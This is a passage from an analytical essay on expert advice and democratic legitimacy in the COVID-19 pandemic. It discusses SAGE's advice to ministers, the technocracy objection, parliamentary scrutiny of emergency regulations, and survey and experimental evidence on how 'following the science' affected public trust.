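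Lombardelli's explanation was partly that nobody could say what would have happened to the economy without a lockdown. Suppose output would fall by 20% with a lockdown and by 12% without one, because frightened people stay at home and sick people can't work (both figures are invented). The lockdown then accounts for 8 percentage points of the fall, not all 20. The fall without a lockdown is very hard to estimate, but the epidemiologists didn't know how people would behave either, and they published projections with their assumptions stated. Economists could have done the same for two or three scenarios, and even a wide range would have given ministers an economic estimate to weigh against the projected deaths.

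Hallett says economic considerations were significant when the government eased restrictions in England in the summer of 2020, but that the government did not publish its economic advice, although it eventually published SAGE's advice. The public might therefore reasonably have concluded that the government had considered only science. Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice.

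### Can an adviser be neutral?

Some people doubt that honest brokers exist, but Pielke's definition requires only a commitment to making the range of options clear. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* sets a stricter standard, describing the honest broker as having "no stake or stated interest in the outcome". No adviser could meet that standard in 2020, since all of them could catch the virus, and many had children at home or elderly parents.

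Even light advice requires value judgments, as Birch accepts, because nobody can describe every possible policy and a broker has to leave some out. Arbiters make value judgments too. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *roger pielke jr podcast transcript* (2023), Pielke gives vaccine approval as an example of arbitration that experts generally do well. Yet a committee that approves a vaccine has to call it safe, and calling it safe relies on a bridge premise.

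For these reasons, advisers cannot be perfectly neutral, but their advice can be more or less fair. An epidemiologist who describes a 3-week closure hardly influences the board by leaving out a 17-day one, but she makes much of its decision if she leaves out everything shorter than 8 weeks. A practical test is whether people who favour different policies can each find their own on the list, with its consequences described in a way they would accept as fair.

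SAGE would have had trouble passing that test, partly because of who took part. Vallance acknowledged that the organisers tended to appoint experts they already knew. One member of the modelling group complained that two London institutions dominated it. The Scottish government's advisory group had no specialist in health economics or ethics. SAGE also issued its advice as a consensus. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, thought this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular course of action.

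Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended the consensus. He said that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's view. That is a good reason for advisers to agree on the facts where possible, but it doesn't justify agreeing on a policy. Hallett wants future advisory groups to keep the consensus on evidence, explain how confident they are, and add options for ministers to choose from, an approach Pielke would call honest brokering.

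### When declining to recommend costs lives

A menu of options is of little use to a minister who can't understand it. Vallance wrote in his private notes in July 2020 that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". If infections are doubling every four days, a minister who doesn't understand what that means may think he can safely take a fortnight to decide. This supports Birch's claim that a neutral presentation sometimes fails, and that a plain instruction may then save lives.

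Birch thinks SAGE should have recommended its whole shortlist of measures on 21 September 2020. The five measures were a short lockdown, a ban on visiting other households, closing bars and restaurants, moving university teaching online, and advice to work from home. The government adopted only the last and added milder rules of its own, such as cutting the limit on wedding guests from 30 to 15. Cases kept growing, and a second national lockdown followed. If SAGE had recommended the whole list, Birch argues, ministers would have had to adopt it or openly defy their advisers. That might have worked, though a government willing to ignore four of the five suggestions might also have ignored an instruction to adopt them all.

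The same argument is uncomfortable when applied to 5 March, when SAGE favoured milder measures. Suppose that a plain instruction raises the chance that ministers act from 50% to 80%, and that the action saves 20,000 lives if the advisers are right and causes 20,000 extra deaths if they are wrong. On average, the instruction saves 4,800 lives if the advisers have a 90% chance of being right, but causes 1,200 extra deaths if they have a 40% chance. Birch replies that SAGE's belief on 5 March was not justified, because it rested on too few options and on pessimistic assumptions, such as that no vaccine would arrive in time. That is fair, but the advisers presumably thought their belief was justified. Advisers who are wrong in an emergency will often believe that they meet his first condition.

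Advisers can also be blunt without choosing the goal. On 16 March SAGE could have told ministers, "If you want to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, nothing milder than this will do it, and every four days you wait will double the number of infections." This is light advice by Birch's definition, and no minister could mistake it for permission to wait. It would fail only if ministers did not share the goal or did not believe the advisers. If they did not share the goal, the advisers would need a very good reason to press on, because the question would then be whether experts have the right to override an elected government's goals.

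When advisers recommend a policy, Birch wants them to say what would make them regret it. Advisers who recommend closing schools, for example, should say that children would suffer for nothing if most people had already caught the virus without symptoms, and explain why it would be reckless to bet on that. SAGE gave no such warning when it favoured milder measures on 5 March. If it had told ministers that the plan could lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine arrived in time, one of them might have asked how likely that was.

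## The technocracy objection

Many people who disliked the pandemic restrictions complained that unelected scientists were running the country. They were describing technocracy, rule by people chosen for technical expertise rather than by elected representatives. Other people wanted more of it. *Trust, technocracy, and the public servant's bargain* (Wesley and Goertz, 2025) discusses calls in Canada for public health officials to make more of the decisions themselves. The reasoning is that politicians avoid unpleasant measures because they want to be popular, while an official who never faces an election could act in time and save lives.

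The objection to technocracy would hold even if that were true. It goes roughly like this:

1. A law that binds everyone needs a justification that citizens can contest.
2. A pandemic law rests partly on a value judgment, such as how much schooling to give up to avert a death.
3. Expertise gives people knowledge of the facts, but no authority over that value judgment.
4. If officials present the value judgment as a scientific finding, most citizens can't contest it.
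5. So a law that officials justify only as "what the science requires" lacks the justification it needs.

People can contest a law and still lose. A parent who argues against closing schools and loses still has to keep her child at home, but she can say that the board chose badly and campaign to replace it.

### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it.

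Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A government that wanted to hand power to the best epidemiologists in October 2020 would first have had to choose between those who signed the Great Barrington Declaration and those who signed the John Snow Memorandum. Estlund adds that educated people may share biases nobody has noticed, and that the harm from these biases could outweigh the benefits of their education.

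Estlund does allow for emergencies. If a flight attendant tells a passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash, he thinks the passenger has to obey, because refusing her authority would be wrong. The first days of lockdown were a little like this. But everyone at the crash site has the same goal, and the flight attendant's authority wouldn't last for a year.

Stephen John makes a similar point in The Philosophers' Magazine. If you are driving to a hotel and a friend who knows the area shouts "turn left", it would be odd to tell her to stick to the facts, because you both know where you want to go and she knows the way. In a second version, wolves are howling, and your friend doesn't know the area but half remembers a map you have lost. Her guess is worth having, but you have to decide whether it is good enough to risk the wolves. John thinks pandemic policy is harder still,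 because governments have several goals at once.

Human rights standards also treat evidence as only part of what a restriction needs. *The Post-Normal Challenges of COVID-19* (Rainey, Mormina and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Siracusa principles, which are internationally agreed conditions for limiting rights. A restriction must be lawful, serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, be the least intrusive means available, rest on scientific evidence and not be arbitrary. Scientists can help with several of these conditions, for instance by estimating whether a milder measure would work. But as Rainey and colleagues point out, the least restrictive option may differ between households.

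### Habermas's three models

In an essay from the 1960s, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways experts and politicians can work together. In the decisionistic model, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires and politicians carry it out. Habermas preferred the pragmatistic model, in which the two question each other and public discussion influences both. People often revise their goals when they learn what pursuing them would involve, and researchers look for new options when they learn what people need.

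The hypothetical school board could work in any of these ways. In the decisionistic model, the board privately decides that preventing a death is worth 20,000 pupil-weeks and asks the epidemiologist whether closing schools meets that standard. In the technocratic model, the epidemiologist tells the board that schools must close. In the pragmatistic model, the board publishes her estimates and holds a meeting. A parent asks whether the youngest children could have lessons outdoors, and the epidemiologist then estimates the effect. A board member hears from families without computers and decides she had undervalued schooling.

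"Follow the science" describes the technocratic model, while SAGE's official role was closer to the decisionistic one. Habermas disliked the decisionistic model because it treats leaders' choice of goals as beyond rational argument. Ministers who say "we decided" instead of attributing their decisions to scientists are more honest, but they still owe the public their reasons.

### Macedo and Lee's case against the health officials

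*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that American politicians gave up their responsibility for pandemic policy and left it to health officials, who imposed sweeping restrictions on weak evidence and gave little thought to the harms. Macedo and Lee also argue that educated professionals then treated disagreement as a moral failing, and that "follow the science" helped them end the discussion. Lee has said that epidemiologists are bound to have some tunnel vision about disease, and that staying at home was far easier for them than for most people. If she is right, epidemiologists had the kind of shared bias that Estlund worries about.

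In a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette (2025), Macedo gave an example of how people treated dissent. An August 2023 article in *JAMA Network Open* classed as misinformation several claims that doctors had made on social media, including the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, concerns about the harms of masking children, and suggestions that infection can contribute to herd immunity. Macedo said that all of these were by then "either true or at least arguable". He is right about herd immunity, since infection leaves people with some protection. Concern about masking children is partly a value judgment. A doctor can exaggerate the harm, but he isn't misinformed just because he thinks a small harm to children matters a great deal.

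Newspapers and political scientists mostly praised the book, while many scientists and doctors attacked it. Much of the argument was about whether restrictions had worked. In an essay that Bunk reposted as *How Did We Fare on COVID-19*, Macedo and Lee compare US states, adjusting for differences in age, obesity, urbanisation and health insurance. States with higher vaccine uptake had fewer deaths, but states with longer school closures or stay-at-home orders did no better than others.

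Comparisons like this can miss a real effect. Suppose one state faces an outbreak that would kill 2,000 people per million, and its restrictions halve the toll. Another faces an outbreak that would kill 1,000 per million, and imposes none. Both end up with 1,000 deaths per million, so the restrictions look useless. Adjusting for age and obesity won't correct this if the first state's outbreak was worse for another reason, such as when the virus arrived. Macedo and Lee, replying to their critics in the Boston Review, said that the most rigorous studies are "consistent with restrictions having no effect on mortality". But an imprecise study can be consistent with both no effect and a large one.

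Michael Stoto, a public health scholar, wrote in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy and Public Health* that Macedo and Lee were right that the political system had failed, but that their review of the science was "seriously flawed". He estimated that 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines were widely available. O'Connor and Weatherall likewise found the book most persuasive on how officials failed to use evidence well and communicate it reliably.

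Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor near Boston, disputed the argument about class in the Boston Review. He wrote that the virus had killed working-class people at high rates, and that they favoured closing schools more than others did. If he is right, officials who closed schools weren't simply imposing the preferences of people with comfortable homes. It would also show that anyone, including Macedo and Lee, can easily misjudge what the public wants.

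The technocracy objection doesn't depend on whether the restrictions prevented deaths. Citizens were entitled to argue about whether the burdens were fair, even if the restrictions saved many lives. And if a legislature had openly chosen the restrictions on reasonable evidence, its decision would have been legitimate even if it turned out to be mistaken and saved no one. Macedo and Lee argue both that officials shut down debate and that the restrictions failed, which lets critics dispute the second claim without addressing the first.

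### The "anti-science" label

Before Joe Biden's victory speech on 7 November 2020, giant screens beside the stage displayed the message that the people had chosen science. Nearly 74 million Americans had voted for Donald Trump. In *Was "Science" on the Ballot?*, published in *Science* in February 2021, Hilgartner, Hurlbut and Jasanoff argue that calling these voters "anti-science" confuses disagreement about which values matter with disagreement about the facts. They think many people who resisted masks or lockdowns were objecting to experts' authority to decide how people should live.

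They draw on a study of 16 countries' responses to the pandemic, which found that countries adopted very different policies based on the same evidence. They say the United States was the only country where people consistently described policy disagreements as being for or against science. In Germany and Australia, opposing parties agreed on policies in what they saw as the national interest. In Britain, India and Japan, critics questioned the wisdom of government decisions, and sometimes the motives behind them, without denying that the disease was serious.

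The label also discourages people from seeking compromise. During the HIV epidemic, American states debated whether to make spreading the virus through sex a crime. Hilgartner and colleagues describe how gay communities argued for privacy and against discrimination, and say that restrictions tended to be weaker where those communities were large and well organised. Officials who had dismissed these communities as opponents of science would have had no reason to listen to them.

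But Hilgartner and colleagues go too far when they say that refusal to accept facts did not cause the stalemates over climate change and masks. Some Americans believed that the virus was a hoax. As O'Connor and Weatherall note, opinion also divided along ideological lines on the factual question of whether antiviral drugs worked. Values can also influence what people believe about the facts, because somebody who hates a lockdown has a motive to believe that the virus is harmless.

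### Who actually decided

Macedo and Lee's book, like the complaint about scientists running the country, assumes that experts had the power to decide. That is doubtful in the United States. Rogé Karma pointed out in *The Atlantic* that Donald Trump was president throughout 2020 and often played the virus down. State governors issued most of the restrictions, and they made very different choices. Lee herself told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that the guidance available to governors was contradictory and unclear. If so, governors still had to make the decisions themselves. Experts probably had more power over details, such as the six feet between desks, because few school boards wanted to tell parents that they had picked a different number.

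Cases where politicians and experts disagree are the best evidence of who is in charge. The UK's first lockdown is weak evidence because by then ministers and SAGE wanted much the same thing. In July 2020, ministers reopened pubs and restaurants in England although their scientific advisers had warned of the risks. In September, they rejected the short lockdown on SAGE's list of measures. Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat politician, complained that the government seemed to be led by the science only when it matched the prime minister's views.

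British ministers therefore had the power all along, and used the experts as cover. This is a different problem from technocracy, in which experts rule and elected politicians should take the decisions back. These ministers already had the decisions and should have to defend them. Sidelining the scientists would not make ministers more accountable, and might deprive them of good advice.

Sweden came much closer to rule by experts. Its constitution bars ministers from telling a public agency how to decide an individual case, and governments customarily give agencies a good deal of independence. The Public Health Agency largely set the country's pandemic policy, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained it to the public. In 2022 an official commission concluded that the government had depended too heavily on the agency's assessments and that the agency's director-general should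 not have borne so much responsibility. The commission judged that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but it objected to how Sweden had made its decisions and to some of the decisions themselves.

Sweden's approach complicates the view that technocracy means lockdown. Macedo and Lee complain that Americans dismissed that approach, but health officials had more say in Sweden than in the United States. According to Hilgartner and colleagues, Swedish citizens' priorities substantially influenced how strict the measures were. But a policy can suit the public without the public having chosen it, and Swedes who disagreed had fewer ways to hold an agency to account than they would have had with a minister. Still, the experts led partly because politicians let them, since ministers could have proposed stricter laws.

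Donadelli and Gregory (2022), in *Speaking Truth to Power and Power to Truth*, compare New Zealand with Brazil. They call New Zealand's response effective "if technocratic", and note that a university epidemiologist who publicly criticised its elimination strategy quickly became a professional outcast. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro called COVID-19 a "little flu" and publicly questioned masks and vaccines. Both cases fit the distinction Rainey and colleagues draw between effectiveness and legitimacy. A government can control a virus well while leaving too little room for dissent, and an elected president can overrule the experts and do great harm.

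### Laws that Parliament saw late

Parliament had less control over British pandemic policy than the public might have assumed, mostly because ministers bypassed it. Ministers imposed most restrictions through regulations, which they can write without passing a new Act. Under the "draft affirmative" procedure, Parliament has to approve a regulation before it takes effect. Under the "made affirmative" procedure, the regulation takes effect before Parliament votes on it. Under the "made negative" procedure, it takes effect and stays in force unless Parliament votes to cancel it.

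By the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2021, ministers had made 425 Covid regulations, 398 of them (94%) under one of the two procedures that let a rule take effect before any vote. The figures come from Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers (Constitution Committee Report)* (2022), the record of a House of Lords debate. England's first lockdown became law on 26 March 2020, but the House of Commons did not debate the regulations until 4 May.

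The public also had trouble finding out what the law was. Johnson told people on 23 March that they must stay at home, three days before any regulation required it. According to Local Government Lawyer's *UK government misrepresented the law and eluded parliamentary oversight when implementing legislation*, a Lords committee found that government statements did not distinguish public health advice from legal requirements, and that police had wrongly enforced advice. Someone listening to a briefing might therefore not have known whether a minister was reporting a finding, recommending a precaution or announcing a new criminal offence.

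In her Inquiry report, Hallett recommended making the draft affirmative procedure standard for wide-ranging emergency powers. Ministers could depart from it in exceptional cases, but regulations made that way should expire, typically within two months. She also recommended that ministers report to Parliament every two months on how they were using their powers. The Cabinet Office replied in March 2026 that expiry dates and reports "can be useful", but that emergencies would need a case-by-case approach. Hallett's recommendation already allows for exceptions, so the government in effect declined to accept that ministers should have to justify them.

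### The case for delegation

Elected governments routinely delegate decisions and could do little otherwise. Wesley and Goertz, who oppose technocracy, accept that public servants make many decisions every day without direct oversight. They consider this legitimate because the law limits what officials may do and ministers answer to the legislature for what officials decide. On this view, a health agency that closes a restaurant under an Act of Parliament threatens democracy no more than a food inspector does.

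This is a good defence when the legislature has made the main value judgment. Suppose the school board votes in public that averting a death is worth 20,000 pupil-weeks, and tells the epidemiologist to close the schools for 8 weeks whenever she expects that to avert more than 4 deaths. She has real power, but parents know what standard she is applying and whom to blame for it. If the board tells her only to "keep people safe", it leaves her to choose the standard.

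Wesley and Goertz also doubt that independent officials would stay politically neutral. A government that has to give a medical officer sweeping powers will want to appoint someone who shares its views. Officials who don't need votes also have less reason than politicians to persuade people to accept a rule, and may rely more on enforcement. Trotter notes that coercion becomes more necessary but less effective as resistance grows. An unpopular rule could therefore save fewer lives than a milder one that most people follow.

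Speed is a better argument for acting without a vote. Infections were doubling every few days in March 2020, so ministers had good reason to act first. But speed justifies delaying a vote only by a few days, and the UK already had a law for this. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, and they expire after 30 days. Ministers instead used an older public health law with weaker checks.

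### Proposed repairs

Publishing advice would make it much harder for ministers to use experts as cover. If SAGE records in its minutes that a measure is "a political decision", a minister can't easily claim that the science required it. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish the advice they receive. The Cabinet Office agreed that transparency matters but said that the government of the day should weigh the risks against factors including "the maturity of the technical advice and public opinion". It may be reasonable to hold back a half-finished analysis for a few days, but public opinion is a poor reason to withhold advice, because people need the advice most when they are arguing about the policy.

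Without an expiry date, a regulation lasts until its opponents assemble a majority to cancel it. If it lapses after two months, a minister who wants to renew it has to explain why it is still justified, given two more months of evidence. Such a limit would have suited school closures, which were easier to defend in their first weeks than later.

Citizens' panels could help with the value judgments. Rainey and colleagues want public deliberation that includes everyone with a stake in the problem, and Hilgartner and colleagues want forums where citizens can question scientists. A panel might tell ministers that people would accept closed pubs more readily than closed schools, and why. But Estlund's question applies to panels too. Forty randomly chosen people have no more right to give orders than forty epidemiologists, so a panel should advise the legislature and leave the decision to it.

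In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court that would add public scrutiny of experts' claims. The idea goes back to the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wanted scientists to act as judges and rule only on facts. Pamuk would have citizens judge instead, because the disputed facts often depend on value judgments. Experts with opposing views would question each other in front of these citizens.

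In the school district, the epidemiologist who estimates that 10 deaths would be averted would have to explain the assumption that children spread the virus as much as adults. The one who estimates 2 would have to say what happens if she is wrong. Citizens could then judge which mistake would be worse. Such a hearing would have been impractical in March 2020, but there was time for one before that September's decisions. If a rule had an expiry date, the government would have a reason to hold a hearing before asking Parliament to renew it.

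## How the slogan and open advocacy affect public trust

Mills predicted that experts and politicians would eventually lose credibility by talking of following the science, and many people now say that they have. Kristen Panthagani, an American doctor, makes this case in *Science, Policy, and Values*, an article in the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist. During the pandemic, many people had to choose between getting vaccinated and losing their job, and some who resented this looked for reasons to believe that the vaccines were useless or deadly. Meanwhile, health officials presented the mandates as the scientifically correct choice and called opponents "anti-science". Panthagani argues that when people hear a judgment about liberty described as science, they start to treat science as a matter of opinion and then doubt the vaccine data too.

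This is plausible, but she offers no data for it. She would need to show that trust in science fell and that mixing science with policy caused the fall. Surveys can help show that trust fell, but they are much less useful for showing why.

### Trust rose in 2020 and then fell

The largest survey is the Wellcome Global Monitor, run by Wellcome, a health research charity in London. The 2025 round covered more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. The comparison over time covers the 108 countries surveyed in all three rounds, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026).

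| Share of respondents | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in science | 77% | 80% | 72% |
| Little or no trust in science | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| A lot of trust in scientists | 34% | 43% | 32% |

Trust in science fell by 8 points from its 2020 peak but by only 5 from 2018. The comparison with 2018 is fairer because in 2020 people were waiting for scientists to end the pandemic, and some of their trust was probably temporary.

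The rise in trust in 2020 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the slogan damaged it. More in Common's *Institutional trust Science* dates Wellcome's British interviews to 19 October to 16 November 2020. By then ministers had spent much of the year saying they were following or listening to the science, and 63% of people still said they trusted science a lot. The damage may have come later, when people grew tired of the restrictions or decided that the restrictions had failed, but then it is hard to tell whether they were reacting to the slogan or to the restrictions themselves.

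In a British survey published in April 2026, only 34% of respondents trusted science a lot, though 84% had at least some trust. In the *Nature* feature *The surprising truth about trust in science*, Pearson (2026) reports this as one of several "emerging fractures". Part of the drop since Wellcome's 2020 survey may come from a change of method. More in Common, which ran the new survey, notes that Wellcome interviewed its 1,000 respondents by landline and included Northern Ireland.

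The slogan also doesn't explain where trust fell. Ministers in London, Belfast and Dublin all claimed to follow the science, but Western and Southern Europe were the only regions where trust was higher in 2025 than in 2018, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern* (2026). In Germany, the share of people with a lot of trust rose from 54% to 67%, then fell to 60%. In sub-Saharan Africa, trust fell in every survey round. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told reporters that people there had struggled to get vaccines and concluded that science wasn't meant for them.

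Financial security also seems to matter. Between 2020 and 2025, strong trust fell by 16 points among people struggling financially and by 10 among those living comfortably. John-Arne Røttingen, Wellcome's chief executive, thinks the politicisation of science during the pandemic probably contributed to the overall decline, but as Gale reported for Business Standard, the survey doesn't establish the cause. The slogan could still have reduced trust in Britain while something else raised it.

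### The partisan gap in the United States

American figures fit the common claim better. In Pew Research Center surveys that Pearson cites, the share of Republicans and people who lean Republican with confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest fell from 85% in 2020 to 65% in 2025. Among Democrats it barely moved, from 91% to 90%. That is roughly what one would expect if people who disliked the restrictions had turned against the scientists associated with them.

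But Republicans had also heard Donald Trump disparage leading scientists, and the polls don't show how much he and the slogan each affected their trust. Confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell over the same period. The slogan wasn't about those groups, so at least some of the decline in trust in scientists probably had a broader cause.

The partisan gap is also older than the pandemic. In the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in science since 1973, it appeared between about 2005 and 2010. The political scientist James Druckman thinks the gap arose partly because people changed parties. If each party has 100 supporters, 70 of whom trust science, and ten trusting Republicans switch places with ten distrustful Democrats, trust becomes 80% among Democrats and 60% among Republicans, although nobody has changed their mind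 about science. This kind of switching is usually slow, so it explains the gap's early growth better than it explains a 20-point fall in five years.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than to the science. If she is right, some people who tell pollsters they distrust scientists believe most scientific findings but reject the slogan as a call to support particular policies. Pollsters can't distinguish them from people who doubt the findings by asking only about "trust in science."

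### What happened to the CDC

The steepest recent fall in trust came after the pandemic. *One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, compares how many American adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations in a poll of 3,343 in March 2025 and a poll of 2,205 a year later.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
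| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

The timing of this decline makes anger over pandemic policy seem an unlikely cause. The same series of polls had put trust in the CDC at between 74% and 78% from February 2022 until the spring of 2025. The slogan also seems unlikely to have alienated Democrats, who had mostly liked it.

A much better explanation is that the second Trump administration had put new people in charge of federal health agencies, including Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. In a 2025 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 76% of Democrats expected to lose trust in federal health recommendations under the new leaders, and 57% of Republicans expected to gain it. Trust did fall among Democrats, but it rose by only 4 points among Republicans.

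In the 2026 poll, 68% of adults agreed that the personal beliefs of federal health agencies' leaders had too much influence on the agencies' recommendations. People seem to judge a health agency partly by who runs it, and an agency that loses one party's trust may not gain the other's.

The pandemic may have damaged Republicans' trust in the CDC earlier. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Poll Finds Public Trust in CDC At Its Lowest Point* (2026) quotes Drew Altman, head of the health research organisation KFF, as saying in early 2026 that 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans had trusted the CDC six years before. In the Harvard poll, 63% of Republicans trusted the agency's recommendations by the spring of 2025. The two organisations asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in wording probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point gap.

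Results reported as "trust in the CDC" can differ greatly depending on the wording of the question, though. In January, KFF (2026) asked whether people trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans did. Two months later, the Harvard poll asked about trust in the agency's recommendations to improve health, and Republicans were much more trusting than Democrats.

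### Experiments on scientists who take sides

An experiment can show whether a message affects trust, which these polls can't, because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes an experiment that John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran in the summer of 2014. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The researchers compared how credible people found him after reading the different versions.

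Five of the six versions did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is equally a policy demand. People seemed to tolerate advocacy in general but object to the nuclear proposal.

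This is good news for scientists who want to be issue advocates, but the experiment could have missed small effects. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point (an invented figure), an experiment with about 200 people per version would miss a real drop of 0.2 points about half the time. A drop that small hardly matters after one post, but it could matter after hundreds. Wilson's readers also had nothing immediate to lose, whereas a scientist who calls for a lockdown is asking her audience to stay at home next week.

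*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments on how people respond when a scientist discloses her values. Participants considered a hypothetical scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In one experiment she only assessed the evidence, and in the other she recommended a policy. The researchers varied whether she disclosed any values and whether her conclusion fitted or conflicted with them. They also accounted for whether participants shared those values.

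Scientists who acknowledged their values tended to look less credible, though the effect depended on the circumstances. Elliott and colleagues treated the evidence as preliminary. If acknowledging values does reduce credibility, each scientist has an incentive to keep quiet, even if everyone would be better off knowing which values had influenced the research.

Supporting a political party seems riskier for public trust than supporting a policy. In October 2020 *Nature* went well beyond describing the evidence on the virus when it endorsed Joe Biden for president. When Americans rate invented profiles of academics, they tend to find the politically neutral ones most credible and to trust the others less the more partisan their posts are. This happens to academics on both the left and the right, and the loss of trust is largest among people on the opposite side. These results give scientists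 a reason to be careful about supporting parties, but they don't show that recommending masks or open schools would reduce trust as much.

### A direct test of the slogan

The experiments on Wilson and on bisphenol A concern scientists who are open about what they want or value. Critics of the slogan object to people presenting a value judgment as a finding, and neither experiment compares that practice with open advocacy. RAND Europe's *Examining public trust in science*, a review for Wellcome, found few experiments on trust in science and few studies that follow the same people over time.

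The hypothetical school board shows what a direct test would look like. Researchers could tell everyone that the board is closing its schools for 8 weeks and expects this to avert four deaths. They would then randomly give people one of two justifications:

- "We are following the science."
- "We think preventing four deaths is worth the loss of 80,000 pupil-weeks of schooling."

Researchers would ask participants whether they believe the estimate, whether they accept the closure and how much they trust scientists. They would then announce that closing had averted only two deaths and ask the same questions again. The second round matters most because critics of the slogan mainly predict that people will blame science when a policy goes wrong. The slogan might look worse in that round even if it looked better in the first.

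If about 70% of people trust scientists to begin with, the experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Even then, it would measure the effect of hearing the slogan once, whereas people in Britain heard it for months.

### What people want from scientists

Many people wanted scientists to take charge, though critics of the slogan sometimes write as if ministers had forced it on the public. *A desire for authoritative science* (Post, Bienzeisler and Lohöfener, 2021) reports a survey of 1,513 Germans conducted between 9 and 14 April 2020, during the first lockdown. Respondents rated their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with four statements about how medical scientists and politicians should work together. The average across the four was 4.07, and "Medical researchers should clearly tell policymakers what to do in a crisis"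 scored 4.10.

People wanted this more strongly if they had followed the news to find definite information, or if they believed that medical knowledge is certain and doesn't change. Those who had looked for different opinions in order to form their own wanted it less. The average respondent also thought, though less firmly, that journalists should question virologists' recommendations (3.52), so many people must have held both views.

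Armin Laschet, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, found out how strong these expectations were when he said in a radio interview that virologists would not tell him what decisions he had to make. That is a fair description of how democracy is supposed to work, but social media users accused him of ignoring science. A politician who watched this would have learned that it is safer to say "we are following the science."

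The German survey probably overstates the demand for rule by scientists, though. All four statements favoured a strong role for them, and some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. None mentioned anything people might have to give up. Post and colleagues also asked their questions just as public argument about ending the lockdown was beginning, and opinion may have changed once people heard more about lost schooling and income.

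Later surveys suggest that the public wants scientists involved in policy but is less united about what they should do. Researchers questioned 71,922 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023, and published the results in 2025. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 out of 5. According to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*, 52% thought that scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% thought that they should not advocate specific policies. Scientists can be involved by setting out options, as Pielke's honest broker does, so the 52% who want more involvement don't necessarily want instructions. The 23% figure suggests that most people don't firmly object to open advocacy, which fits Kotcher's result.

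### Should scientists label their value judgments?

Panthagani advises scientists to "be clear what's data and what's values". She thinks they may argue for their opinions as long as the audience can tell when they are doing it. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, also favour openness about values, because they think it unrealistic to keep value judgments out of policy-relevant research.

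The bisphenol A experiments tested scientists who described their personal values, which is different from labelling a value judgment, so the results don't necessarily count against this advice. An epidemiologist who says "I care more about health than about the economy" tells her audience which side she is on, and some of them will stop listening. If she says "closing would avert about four deaths, and whether that is worth 80,000 pupil-weeks is for the board to decide", she tells them which part of the argument depends on evidence. The second statement would probably damage trust in her less, though the experiments can't confirm this.

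Some indirect evidence supports labelling. Britons polled by More in Common chose transparency and making findings accessible as the most effective ways for scientists to earn trust. People aren't always good at predicting what will change their minds, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Respondents in the 68-country survey also rated scientists lower on openness than on other aspects of trustworthiness. Pearson cites research in which people found information more trustworthy when it acknowledged uncertainty than when it sounded overconfident. Acknowledging uncertainty is different from labelling a value judgment, but in both cases the speaker admits that the evidence doesn't settle everything.

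Even when labelled as a finding, an estimate of four deaths can contain judgments about which errors are worse, as the dioxin study did. Philosophers disagree about whether disclosing such judgments is enough. A label can also mislead, as when an adviser says "these are just the data" after leaving out the 3-week closure, an omission that influences the choice.

The better reason for labelling is that the school board owes parents an honest account of its decision, whatever the effect on trust in science. If the school board experiment found that "we are following the science" produced more trust, even after the estimate turned out to be wrong, the extra trust would come from hiding part of that account. High trust also doesn't guarantee good judgment. In a 28-country survey that Pearson cites, 76% of people trusted scientists, while in a 16-country survey 70% believed at least one false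 or unproven health claim. If both figures held in the same population, at least 46% of people would trust scientists and also believe such a claim.

Labelling also helps the people Panthagani worries about most. If officials say that a vaccine prevents serious illness, and that they think this justifies making it compulsory at work, someone can reject the second claim, campaign against the mandate and still get vaccinated.

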